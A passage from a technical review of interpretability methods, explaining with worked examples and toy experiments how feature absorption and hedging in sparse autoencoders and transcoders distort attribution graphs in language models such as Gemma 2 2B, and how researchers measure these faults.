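Error nodes play a large role in real graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error nodes with the largest CLT, and 63% with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. They attribute these errors partly to dictionaries too small to have a latent for every concept. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the CLT's paths are also shorter, so they have fewer chances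 to meet an error node. These percentages also differ from the fraction of activation variance that a dictionary fails to explain, since a direction with low variance can have a large effect on the output.

A large error edge can have causes other than hedging. Shi and colleagues list several, including latents that never fire and sparsity penalties that shrink activations even when a latent's direction is correct. Shrinkage and hedging should look different in a graph. When a latent fires too weakly, the error edge has the same sign as the latent's edge and adds to it. When the snow latent is hedged, the error edge to T is −0.2 on most snow texts and exactly cancels the latent's edge. If the two edges cancel on some prompts and the error edge to the same target is large and positive on others, an analyst has reason to suspect a missing feature.

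In this example the error is also a linear function of the layer's input, equal to the full amount of skiing minus 0.2 times the amount of snow. Research on SAEs is consistent with this. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues predicted SAE errors from the activations with a linear regression. The average R² per coordinate ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it fell as dictionaries got wider. Missing features would produce that pattern, though the regression can't identify them. An attribution graph can't either, because it combines everything the dictionary missed at each token and layer into a single error node.

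### Inhibition that does not exist

Now let f2 be the direction for beaches, which appear in 10% of snow texts and 20% of other texts. The dictionary again has no latent for f2. From the regression, the snow decoder is f1 − 0.1f2 and the bias is 0.2f2. A target labelled "beach holiday", which reads only f2, gets these inputs:

| Text | Snow latent | Bias | Error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
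| Snow and beach | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Snow only | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Beach only | silent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Neither | silent | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

A graph for a text about a snow-covered beach would show snow inhibiting "beach holiday". This sounds plausible, so an analyst might not question it, but the original model has no such connection. The edge reflects only how rarely the two topics occur together in the training data. Switching off the snow latent would appear to confirm the inhibition, because removing −0.1f2 from the output raises the target by 0.1.

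If the features are independent, the decoder's share of f2 is zero, and so is the edge. The missing feature's average goes into the bias, which adds 0.2 to the target's input on every text. The error node adds +0.8 when f2 is present and −0.2 when it is absent. The graph therefore lacks f2's edge but has no false edge.

Both results depend on the decoder bias. Without it, the best decoder is the average output on the texts where the latent fires. In the beach example that average is f1 + 0.1f2, so the false edge is +0.1 instead of −0.1. For independent features, the edge is +0.2 instead of zero. The CLT formula given earlier has no decoder bias, although a latent that is almost always active could act as one.

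Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof assumes positive activations and no biases. Under those assumptions the loss always falls in the positive direction, so the proof doesn't give negative mixing for anti-correlated features, although they say it does. Their trained SAEs do show negative mixing, which the biases in those SAEs would explain.

### When the encoder is blended too

So far the snow latent has had activation 1 on every snow text. But once its decoder contains some skiing, the error is lower if the latent fires more strongly when skiing is present, so training blends skiing into the encoder too. Hedging therefore changes the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, whereas absorption does not. In the hierarchical example without biases, solving for the encoder and decoder together gives 0.24 times as much skiing as snow, close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues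 found in a trained one-latent SAE.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose the encoder and decoder each contain 0.2 times as much skiing as snow, and the firing threshold is zero. Suppose also that skiing now sometimes occurs without snow, as in a text about an indoor dry slope, and that there is a second target, "snowfall", that reads only f1.

| Text | Snow latent's activation | Edge to "snowfall" | Error edge to "snowfall" | Edge to T | Error edge to T |
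|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Snow and skiing | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Skiing only | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The text in the last row doesn't mention snow, but the snow latent still fires and has an edge to "snowfall". If "snowfall" is active for some other reason, the graph will wrongly attribute part of its input to snow. A JumpReLU threshold above 0.2 would stop the latent from firing on such a text, but would leave the false edges in the other two rows.

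The blended encoder gives the skiing source L2 a small path to T. When snow and skiing are both present, the latent receives 1 from L1 and 0.2 from L2. L2 supplies all of T's input from this layer, but the graph now attributes 76% of that input to the error node, 20% to L1 and 4% to L2.

Hedging may also lead analysts to mislabel latents. Analysts often name a latent after the texts that activate it most. The snow latent's activation is 1.2 with skiing and 1 without, so its top examples could be mostly about skiing. An analyst might then call it "winter sports", which would make the edge to "ski resort" look correct and the stronger edge to "snowfall" look odd.

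### Two latents that share one missing feature

Several latents can each contain part of the same missing feature. Suppose the dictionary has separate latents for snow and mountains but still none for skiing. Skiing appears in 20% of texts that have only one of the two, in 40% of texts that have both, and in no texts that have neither. The least-squares solution puts 0.2 of the skiing direction in each decoder.

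On a text about skiing in snowy mountains, T ("ski resort") gets an edge of 0.2 from snow, 0.2 from mountains and 0.6 from the error node. The ideal graph would have one edge of 1 from skiing. The false edge may start at snow in one prompt's graph and at mountains in another's. Grouping latents into a supernode helped for those that respond to "Digital", but it does not help here. The supernode would have an edge of 0.4 to T, which looks like stronger evidence for a connection that the model doesn't have.

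Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that if two otherwise perpendicular latents contain fractions γ₁ and γ₂ of the same missing feature, the cosine similarity of their decoders is γ₁γ₂. For the snow and mountain latents this is only about 0.04. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a single pair of latents is weak evidence of shared blending. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead average the absolute similarity over every pair in the dictionary.

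### Absorption and hedging compared

Making the dictionary wider can replace one wrong edge with another. If the wider dictionary has a skiing latent, the snow latent no longer has to include 0.2 of skiing. (Hedging degree, a measure for trained SAEs, is based on this kind of change.) But if skiing always implies snow, the new latent makes absorption possible. With absorption, the edge from skiing to "ski resort" is correct, but the edge to "snowfall" also comes from the skiing latent, when it should come from the snow latent.

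| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Missing edge | The parent's latent is silent, so it has no node and no edges. | The feature has no latent, or its latent is silent because L0 is too low. |
| Duplicated edge | Several children's latents each carry part or all of the parent's edge. | Several correlated latents each carry a small part of the missing feature's edge. |
| Misattributed edge | A child's latent has an edge that belongs to the parent, often at full strength. | A blended latent has a weak edge whose sign can follow the correlation, even when the missing feature is absent. |
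| Where the lost influence goes | To another latent, and through it to the child's sources. | Mostly to an error node, where tracing stops, and partly to the blended latent. |
| What an analyst would see | A complete-looking path through a specific latent where a general one should fire. | A large error edge beside a weak edge from a related latent, or two edges that cancel. |

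## Toy experiments where the right answer is known

The derivations so far start from a given set of weights. Toy experiments are the easiest way to test whether training produces such weights, because the experimenter chooses the true features or writes the mechanism by hand and can compare the trained dictionary with the right answer. Of the four sets of experiments below, two used SAEs, one used a transcoder, and one compared a CLT with a PLT. None included an attribution graph, so the edge values given here are calculated from the weights and activations.

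### Four features, one of them a child

To test absorption, Chanin and colleagues generated 50-dimensional vectors from four true features with perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the vectors and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always with strength 1. The SAE had four latents, as many as there were features, and trained on 100 million vectors.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still in 5% of all vectors, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 kept a clean decoder but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 wrote the directions of both features. Features 2 and 3, which were still independent, kept their clean latents.

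Since the firing rates, width and penalty stayed the same, this is good evidence that the hierarchy caused the absorption. Feature 1 is present in a fifth of the vectors that contain feature 0, so on those vectors a later latent that reads only feature 0 would have an incoming edge from the wrong latent.

Real hierarchies often have exceptions. In a variant of the experiment, feature 1 occurred with feature 0 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. Absorption was now partial. With both features present, the latent for feature 1 had activation 1.05 and the latent for feature 0 had 0.67. With feature 1 alone, its latent had activation 0.95. These activations imply that the decoder for feature 1 contains about 0.3 of the feature 0 direction. A target that reads only feature 0 would then get these edges:

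| Features present | Edge from latent 0 | Edge from latent 1 | Error edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1 | silent | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.67 | about 0.33 | about 0 | 1 |
| 1 only | silent | about 0.3 | about −0.3 | 0 |

In a strict hierarchy, a child feature never occurs without its parent, so absorption never creates an edge for an absent parent. When the hierarchy has exceptions, absorption does create such edges, and the error node has to cancel them, as it does under hedging.

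Absorption also appeared without a penalty on activations. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the highest activations in each batch, on 12 features. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of all inputs. The SAE could use an average of two latents per input, but the average input contained 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 features. If one latent covers the parent and child together, the average number of latents needed drops to 1.9, which is within the limit. The experiment shows absorption under a limit that is a little too tight, and a looser limit might give a different result.

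Sparsity pressure can also eliminate the children instead of the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this outcome, in which a single parent latent replaces the latents for its children. In their toy data, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a private part of length α. Suppose k children are present and each active latent costs λ. One latent per child reconstructs the vector exactly and costs λk. The parent latent alone costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

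λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two children and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs directly on simulated data, and the results matched the formula in all 30 settings they tried. Trained SAEs, which could also mix the two strategies, came close to the predicted switch in 12 of 16.

The child latents in this comparison already contain the parent's direction, so they are absorbed in Chanin and colleagues' sense. Below the threshold, a target that depends on the parent feature gets k edges from k children. Above it, the target gets one edge from the parent latent, and the influence of the components specific to each child moves to the error node.

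### One latent for two features

The hedging experiments by Chanin and colleagues used an even smaller dictionary, an SAE with one latent for two perpendicular features. Feature f1 was present in 25% of the vectors, and the probability of f2 in each case was the same as in the regression table above. As a control, they gave the SAE a second latent in the two correlated cases.

| Relation between f1 and f2 | What the single latent learned | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty | With two latents |
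|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | f1 alone; the bias contains 0.2 of f2 | None needed | Clean |
| Hierarchy | f1 plus some f2 | None | Absorption |
| Positive correlation | f1 plus some f2 | Removes the blend if strong enough | Clean |
| Negative correlation | f1 minus some f2 | None | Clean |

In the positively correlated case, the single latent blended the two features at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but was clean at 0.1. The two-latent control recovered both features even at 0.001, so the extra latent was enough without a higher penalty. This is the best evidence that a shortage of latents causes hedging, since correlation did no harm once each feature had its own latent.

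To find out which part of the loss was responsible, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for every possible blend in the hierarchical case. They used a latent of length one with the same direction in its encoder and decoder. If θ is the angle between the latent and f1, the expected squared error is

P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂ (1 − sin 2θ)

where P₁ is the probability that f1 occurs alone and P₁₂ the probability that both features occur. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁, which is never at θ = 0 if the features ever occur together. Adding a sparsity penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 hardly moves the minimum. Solving the equation for the two sets of probabilities in the paper gives:

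| P₁ | P₁₂ | Amount of f2 relative to f1 | Squared error, clean latent | Squared error, best blend | False edge when only f1 is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The last column shows the edge to a target that reads only f2. In the snow and skiing example, the false edge was a fifth the size of a correct one. When the child is present most of the time, the false edge can be half the size of a correct one.

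### A transcoder that memorises one data point

Olah trained a transcoder on a model with an exactly known mechanism. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which needs only two ReLU neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is, with a fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1, and otherwise zero. Trained on this data with a tanh penalty, the transcoder learned almost exactly the model's neurons, with one latent for each.

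Olah then replaced about 5% of the training inputs with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and writes p, although the model processes that point like any other. The latents for positive values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained, but their encoders had rotated so that these latents no longer fired on p.

The sparsity penalty explains the change, because it is smaller when one latent fires on p than when three do. When Olah varied the repetition rate and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. The same product appears in the proof of absorption, where the penalty falls by λqδ.

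Simplified weights make the effect on edges easier to follow. Let the memorising latent be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), with decoder (1, 1, 1), and let the latent for x₁ have the encoder x₁ − x₂ − x₃. When x₁ = 1 and the other inputs are zero, only the x₁ latent fires, as it should. On p its pre-activation is −1, and the memorising latent supplies the whole output. (These weights give wrong outputs when exactly two of the three inputs are 1, but such inputs are rare if most numbers are zero.)

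The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, its entries for the first three numbers are:

| Input that changes | Effect on y₁, y₂, y₃ in the model | Effect on y₁, y₂, y₃ in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

If x₁ falls to 0.9, the model returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Olah reports this pattern in the trained transcoder. The model's Jacobian was diagonal, but each transcoder output depended on inputs that should have been irrelevant.

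This is direct evidence about attribution graphs, because a transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of each active latent's decoder multiplied by its encoder, and those same weights determine the edges into and out of the layer. Suppose three earlier latents supply x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a later target reads only y₁. In the model, all of the target's input depends on the source of x₁. In the graph, the path runs through the memorising latent, which gets an equal edge from each of the three sources, so pruning would assign each source a third of the influence. According to the graph, removing the source of x₂ would also reduce the target from 1 to 0, but in the model the target does not change.

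Olah's note does not mention absorption, so the comparison is an inference from the weights. In both cases, a specific latent writes what several latents or a more general latent would otherwise write, and the encoders of the latents it replaces acquire negative terms that keep those latents inactive. However, "short" is a feature of the language model, and a graph affected by absorption only overstates its contribution, while the point p is not a feature of the absolute-value model, so its node has no counterpart there.

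Olah describes the note as very preliminary. It tries one of several proposed remedies, a penalty on differences between the two Jacobians. There is some evidence that the Jacobians of real transcoders also differ from those of the MLPs they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, cosine similarity to the MLPs' Jacobians was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons. Memorisation and absorption could both contribute to that gap, but so could ordinary reconstruction error.

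### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A per-layer transcoder has to match the model's output after every layer. Olah points out that this limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also write to later layers, so one nonlinear step in the CLT can replace several in the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training would produce such a shortcut.

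They wrote the weights of a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible inputs. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if they agree. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of these nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream.

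The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs, and a PLT for comparison. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The PLT's second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the whole expression was true, like the model's neuron. The CLT's second-layer latents never fired. Eight first-layer latents produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them each fired on one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each fired when one of the XORs was false, and set its intermediate values to zero.

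On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, e, g and i are all 1. In the model, the inputs determine e and g, which then determine i. In the CLT's graph, a first-layer latent has a direct edge to anything that takes i as input, and there is no path from e or g. If an intervention stops e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer, i becomes ReLU(−1) = 0 in the model, but the CLT's graph wrongly predicts that i stays at 1.

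### Why the extra decoders are nearly free

A sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active at once, not on how many the dictionary contains. It therefore may not discourage this shortcut, even though a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. The table below compares three idealised dictionaries for the XOR model, assuming that every active latent has activation 1 and that silent neurons incur no penalty. The last column gives the sum of the active latents' decoder lengths when the expression is true.

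| Dictionary | Latents needed | Average number active | Cost when the expression is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per neuron | 5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| A first-layer latent for each input with an active neuron, and a second-layer latent for i | 13 | 1.00 | 2.41 |
| The same first-layer latents, with extra decoders that write i | 12 | 0.75 | 1.73 |

The faithful dictionary needs the fewest latents and has the highest penalty. A PLT could also use the dictionary in the middle row, which memorises the first step much as Olah's transcoder memorised p. Only a CLT can use the dictionary in the last row. The trained CLT learned a different lookup table from the idealised one in that row, and about two of its latents were active on average.

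In general, a latent that writes with strength 1 to N layers has a combined decoder length of √N, because the CLT penalty concatenates its decoder vectors. N separate latents writing the same outputs would have a total length of N. For two layers, that is 1.41 against 2, the same reduction as for a fully absorbed child latent, and the tanh in the penalty can reduce the effect of the extra length further. In a CLT that only limits the number of active latents, additional decoders add no penalty.

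A hierarchy of features does not cause the skipped step, although the arithmetic is similar to that of absorption. Absorption depends on which features occur together, and it disappears when they are independent. Skipping a step requires only that the input to an early layer predict the output of a later one, which is always true in a model without attention. In the XOR experiment, a, b, c and d are independent. The answer i does imply some of the intermediate values, but the PLT learned the second step from the same data.

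The dictionary had 32 latents per layer, twice the number of possible inputs, so it was not too narrow, whereas in hedging it would be. A wider dictionary makes the shortcut easier, because a lookup table needs room for many cases. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table may be impossible when the inputs are as varied as a language model's. The toy experiment shows that training can find the shortcut, but not how common it is at scale. To study that, they compared CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

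### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

One reader of an online write-up of the XOR experiment asked for an input on which the CLT's output differs from the model's, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. In this reader's view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data.

Such an input is easy to find for the idealised lookup table. The latent for (1, −1, 1, −1) can be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others differ only in their signs. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, all of these latents are inactive and the CLT returns 0 for i. In the model, e is 2, so i is 1. A dictionary with one latent per neuron would give the correct answer.

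Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but did not accept this as a definition of faithfulness. Two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently. For example, one model might compute x times y by adding x to itself y times, while another uses the method taught in school. A second commenter thought a faithful one-layer CLT might be possible for this task. Lange replied that it could not be, because the real circuit has two separate steps.

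Lange's stricter standard is the relevant one for attribution graphs, because a graph describes intermediate steps and analysts use it to predict what will happen when they intervene on those steps. Cutting the connection between the two layers puts the model in a state that none of the 16 inputs produces. In that state, predictions based on the CLT's edges are wrong, even though every output is right on the 16 inputs.

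### A language model with known neurons

No toy study from 2026 seems to test transcoders of different widths against a known circuit. In the closest one, *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active on a token. The neurons are mostly easy to interpret, so they can serve as a reference for what a dictionary should find.

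The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time. For each neuron, they found the latent whose decoder was closest to the direction the neuron writes. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. When they allowed only four active latents, it fell to 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

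They conclude that a transcoder, which must reproduce the MLP's behaviour, "cannot resort to" the unfaithful solutions available to an SAE. Olah's experiment contradicts that as a general claim, since his transcoder had the faithful solution available but learned a different one. The Sparse Transformer comparison removes the usual causes of absorption and hedging, because the transcoder has one latent for every neuron and as many active latents as the MLP has active neurons. The score of 0.709 is still well below 1, so something else, perhaps the difficulty of training, must limit the match. The measure also ignores when each latent fires, so a parent latent's decoder could score perfectly even if the latent failed to fire on some inputs that contain its feature.

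In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues did reduce the width, but they used an ordinary dense MLP instead of a transcoder. They trained a network of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron layer. Each new neuron combined about 150 of the original ones, and original neurons that were often active together tended to share the same new neurons. The researchers compare this to absorption, but blending correlated features in a narrow network is closer to hedging. Because the small network had no sparsity constraint, its neurons would probably have been mixtures anyway, so the result is only weak evidence about narrow transcoders.

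### What carries over from SAEs to transcoders

The same incentives apply to transcoders, since the derivations of both faults hold equally for them. In Olah's experiment, a transcoder replaced general latents with a specific one, which reduced the number of active latents. But no one appears to have published the four-feature or one-latent experiment with a transcoder. So it is still an inference, though a well-supported one, that a transcoder would absorb a true parent into its child, or hedge when it is too narrow. The experiment would be easy to run. One could send the same four features through an MLP that gives each its own output direction, then train transcoders of several widths on it.

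Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE might help to detect absorption. This sign is harder to use with a transcoder, because the same concept may have unrelated directions in the MLP's input and output, so the encoder and decoder directions can differ even without absorption.

Real features are also more numerous and more entangled than those in the toy experiments. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides larger artificial data sets for testing SAEs, with adjustable correlations and hierarchies. In its hierarchies, a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. This affects the edges, because partial absorption arose in the toy SAE when the parent's strength varied independently of the child's. If the two strengths always keep the same ratio, the parent latent can disappear from the graph completely. Only measurements on real activations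 can show which assumption better describes a language model.

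## Measurements of absorption and hedging in language-model dictionaries

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, as they do in a toy experiment, so they need another reference to measure absorption or hedging in a real dictionary. For absorption, they have mostly used the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. For hedging, they have enlarged a dictionary and recorded how its original latents changed. Nearly all of these measurements come from SAEs. None measures an edge directly, though one comes close.

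### A latent that stays silent on "short"

Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, on prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained linear probes on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with one learned direction. The probe's direction for S stands in for the true feature "starts with S".

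The researchers then ran Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, on the same activations. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder was closest to the probe. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple. None of the SAEs classified words as well as the probe. In SAEs with a low L0, a letter latent that fired was usually right, but it missed many words that began with its letter. In SAEs with a high L0, the latents missed fewer words but fired more often on words that began with other letters. In a graph, the misses would show up as missing parent nodes, and the false firings as nodes for letters that the word doesn't start with.

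One SAE from layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. On a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired there instead. This second latent's decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of that direction to the residual stream as the main latent usually does.

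To see whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn, adding back the SAE's error so that nothing else changed. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this margin by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed only the probe direction from the "short" latent's decoder and repeated the experiment, the latent no longer had a noticeable effect.

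This is the SAE evidence that comes closest to showing a relocated edge, because it covers both factors in the edge formula. The parent's activation is zero, and the child's small weight times its large activation matches the parent's usual contribution. A later latent that reads the letter direction straight from the residual stream would therefore get an edge from "short" about as strong as the one it normally gets from "starts with S". The projection experiment confirms that the effect comes from the letter component of the decoder, not the rest of it.

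The experiment measured the total effect on the model's answer through every path, whereas an edge in an attribution graph is a direct effect on one target. The SAE also describes activations at only one point, so the experiment doesn't test the more damaging prediction that the source of the letter information loses its path to the answer.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that "short" is not an isolated case. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another letter at its average strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a parent latent that is already inactive removes nothing, although other faults could produce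 it too.

### From one word to an absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a measurement that they could run on hundreds of SAEs.

1. Find the letter's main latents. Train a classifier that may use only k latents, and increase k as long as each extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the false negatives, which are words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
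3. Estimate how much the model's answer depends on each latent for these words. The method is integrated gradients, a faster approximation to removing each latent in turn.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

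The first step keeps feature splitting from being counted as absorption. In one layer-0 SAE, for example, one latent fires on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on words starting with capital "L". Neither fires on all L words, but a reader can easily see what each one covers. An absorbed latent, by contrast, has gaps that a reader would not guess from its label.

The researchers chose the thresholds by hand but report that the results are not very sensitive to them. They say any value from 0.01 to 0.05 would work in the first step. In the fourth step, the similarity threshold could be almost anything between 0 and 0.05, and the required lead could be anything from 0.5 to 3.0.

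At an absorption rate of 10%, a graph would have no node for the letter on a tenth of the words the probe classifies correctly, and one other latent would carry most of the letter's influence. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some with a fixed number of active latents instead of a sparsity penalty.

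Both trends complicate circuit tracing, because analysts want wide dictionaries, which leave less to the error nodes, and few active latents, which make the graphs easier to read.

The measurement stops at layer 17 because, at around layer 18, attention heads copy the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Removing a latent at the word's position in later layers has almost no effect, even if the latent still writes the letter direction. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues in those layers, but this method can't show it.

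The rate is probably too low even in the layers it covers. It misses the cases mentioned earlier, in which several latents share the letter direction, and it misses partial absorption because the main latent still fires weakly. It also gives every word in the test the same weight. An SAE is more likely to have a separate latent for a common word than for a rare one, so absorption may affect a larger share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary.

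### The version in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a set of eight tests for SAEs and applied it to more than 200 of them. Their absorption test works at every layer and includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once. It relies on projections instead of ablations, an option that Chanin and colleagues had described in an appendix. For a latent with activation z and decoder d, a residual-stream vector a and a probe direction p, the latent's share of the letter information is

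share = z (d · p) / (a · p)

The test uses the shares of the main latents and of other latents aligned with the probe. The numerator of each share is also the edge that the latent would have to a target whose encoder is p, if nothing altered the residual stream between them. A share is therefore a fraction of a hypothetical target's input. Unlike the ablations, the calculation doesn't check whether the model has such a target.

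According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), SAEBench gives each dictionary's full absorption score, its absorption fraction (which includes partial cases), the number of split latents, and how much the two absorption scores vary between letters.

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and decreased as L0 rose. This confirms both earlier trends on a separate set of dictionaries. However, every SAE had the same amount of training data, so the widest may have been less fully trained, which could explain part of the width trend.

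The benchmark has had less scrutiny. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six SAEBench tests for random noise and for agreement with known features in synthetic data. Two failed badly. When he compared SAEs that differed in only one setting, just seven of 34 scores separated them more clearly than chance. He left out the absorption test because it is meant to diagnose one fault, not to measure general quality, so its reliability is still an open question. The width trend is large and has appeared in two studies, but a small difference in absorption between two similar dictionaries may well be noise.

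### Looking for absorption without knowing the feature

All these scores need a property with known answers, such as a token's first letter, but most features have no known answers to check against. For instance, an analyst usually can't say in advance that the model has a feature for Alaska, let alone on which tokens it should be present.

One group of researchers tried to get round this by comparing the causal effects of latents. If the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", the two latents should both affect later latents that depend on the letter, but they should never fire on the same token. Using two Gemma Scope SAEs from different layers of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers removed latents in the earlier SAE, recorded the changes in the later one, and searched for pairs of latents that had similar effects but had not fired together in about a million prompts.

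The similarity score did not separate absorbed pairs from other pairs. The scores formed a single cluster instead of two, and the researchers found apparent cases of absorption at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs were unrelated and may have matched by coincidence. Others did fire together on a suitably written prompt. For instance, latents for words starting with E and for pachyderms might never fire together in the data, but both should fire on "elephant". A third kind of false match was a pair of single-word latents, such as those for "Barack" and "Obama", which never fire on the same token but have similar effects.

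There is also a theoretical problem if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature. It then has one latent for "short" and another for the remaining S words. Removing the earlier "short" latent affects only the first, and removing the earlier "starts with S" latent affects only the second, so the two effects don't overlap. The same could happen in an attribution graph with a dictionary at every layer. If several layers absorb the feature, the graph for "short" contains a chain of word latents whose edges don't connect them to the general rule.

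### Hedging degree

To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues used the prediction that giving a missing feature its own latent should remove that feature from the latents that had mixed it in. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made two copies. One copy got 64 new latents and the other stayed as it was, and both then trained on the same further 250 million tokens. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two copies in the decoder of original latent i, with all decoders scaled to length one. The hedging degree is

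h = average over i of ( ‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖ )

P_new projects a vector onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoders, and P_rand projects it onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The second term matters because any change will partly overlap with 64 directions. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a random change would keep about a sixth of its length, or √(64/2304), after projection.

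The measure uses decoders in order to exclude absorption, which changes only the encoder of the parent latent.

In the snow and skiing example, a hedged snow decoder with β = 0.2 is about 0.98f1 + 0.20f2 when scaled to length one. If the new latent represents skiing alone, δ has a projection of about 0.20, which is also the size of the false edge for an activation of 1. But since skiing always implies snow, the new latent may absorb snow and write f1 + f2, which reduces the projection to about 0.12. Hedging degree may therefore underestimate hedging between a parent and its child.

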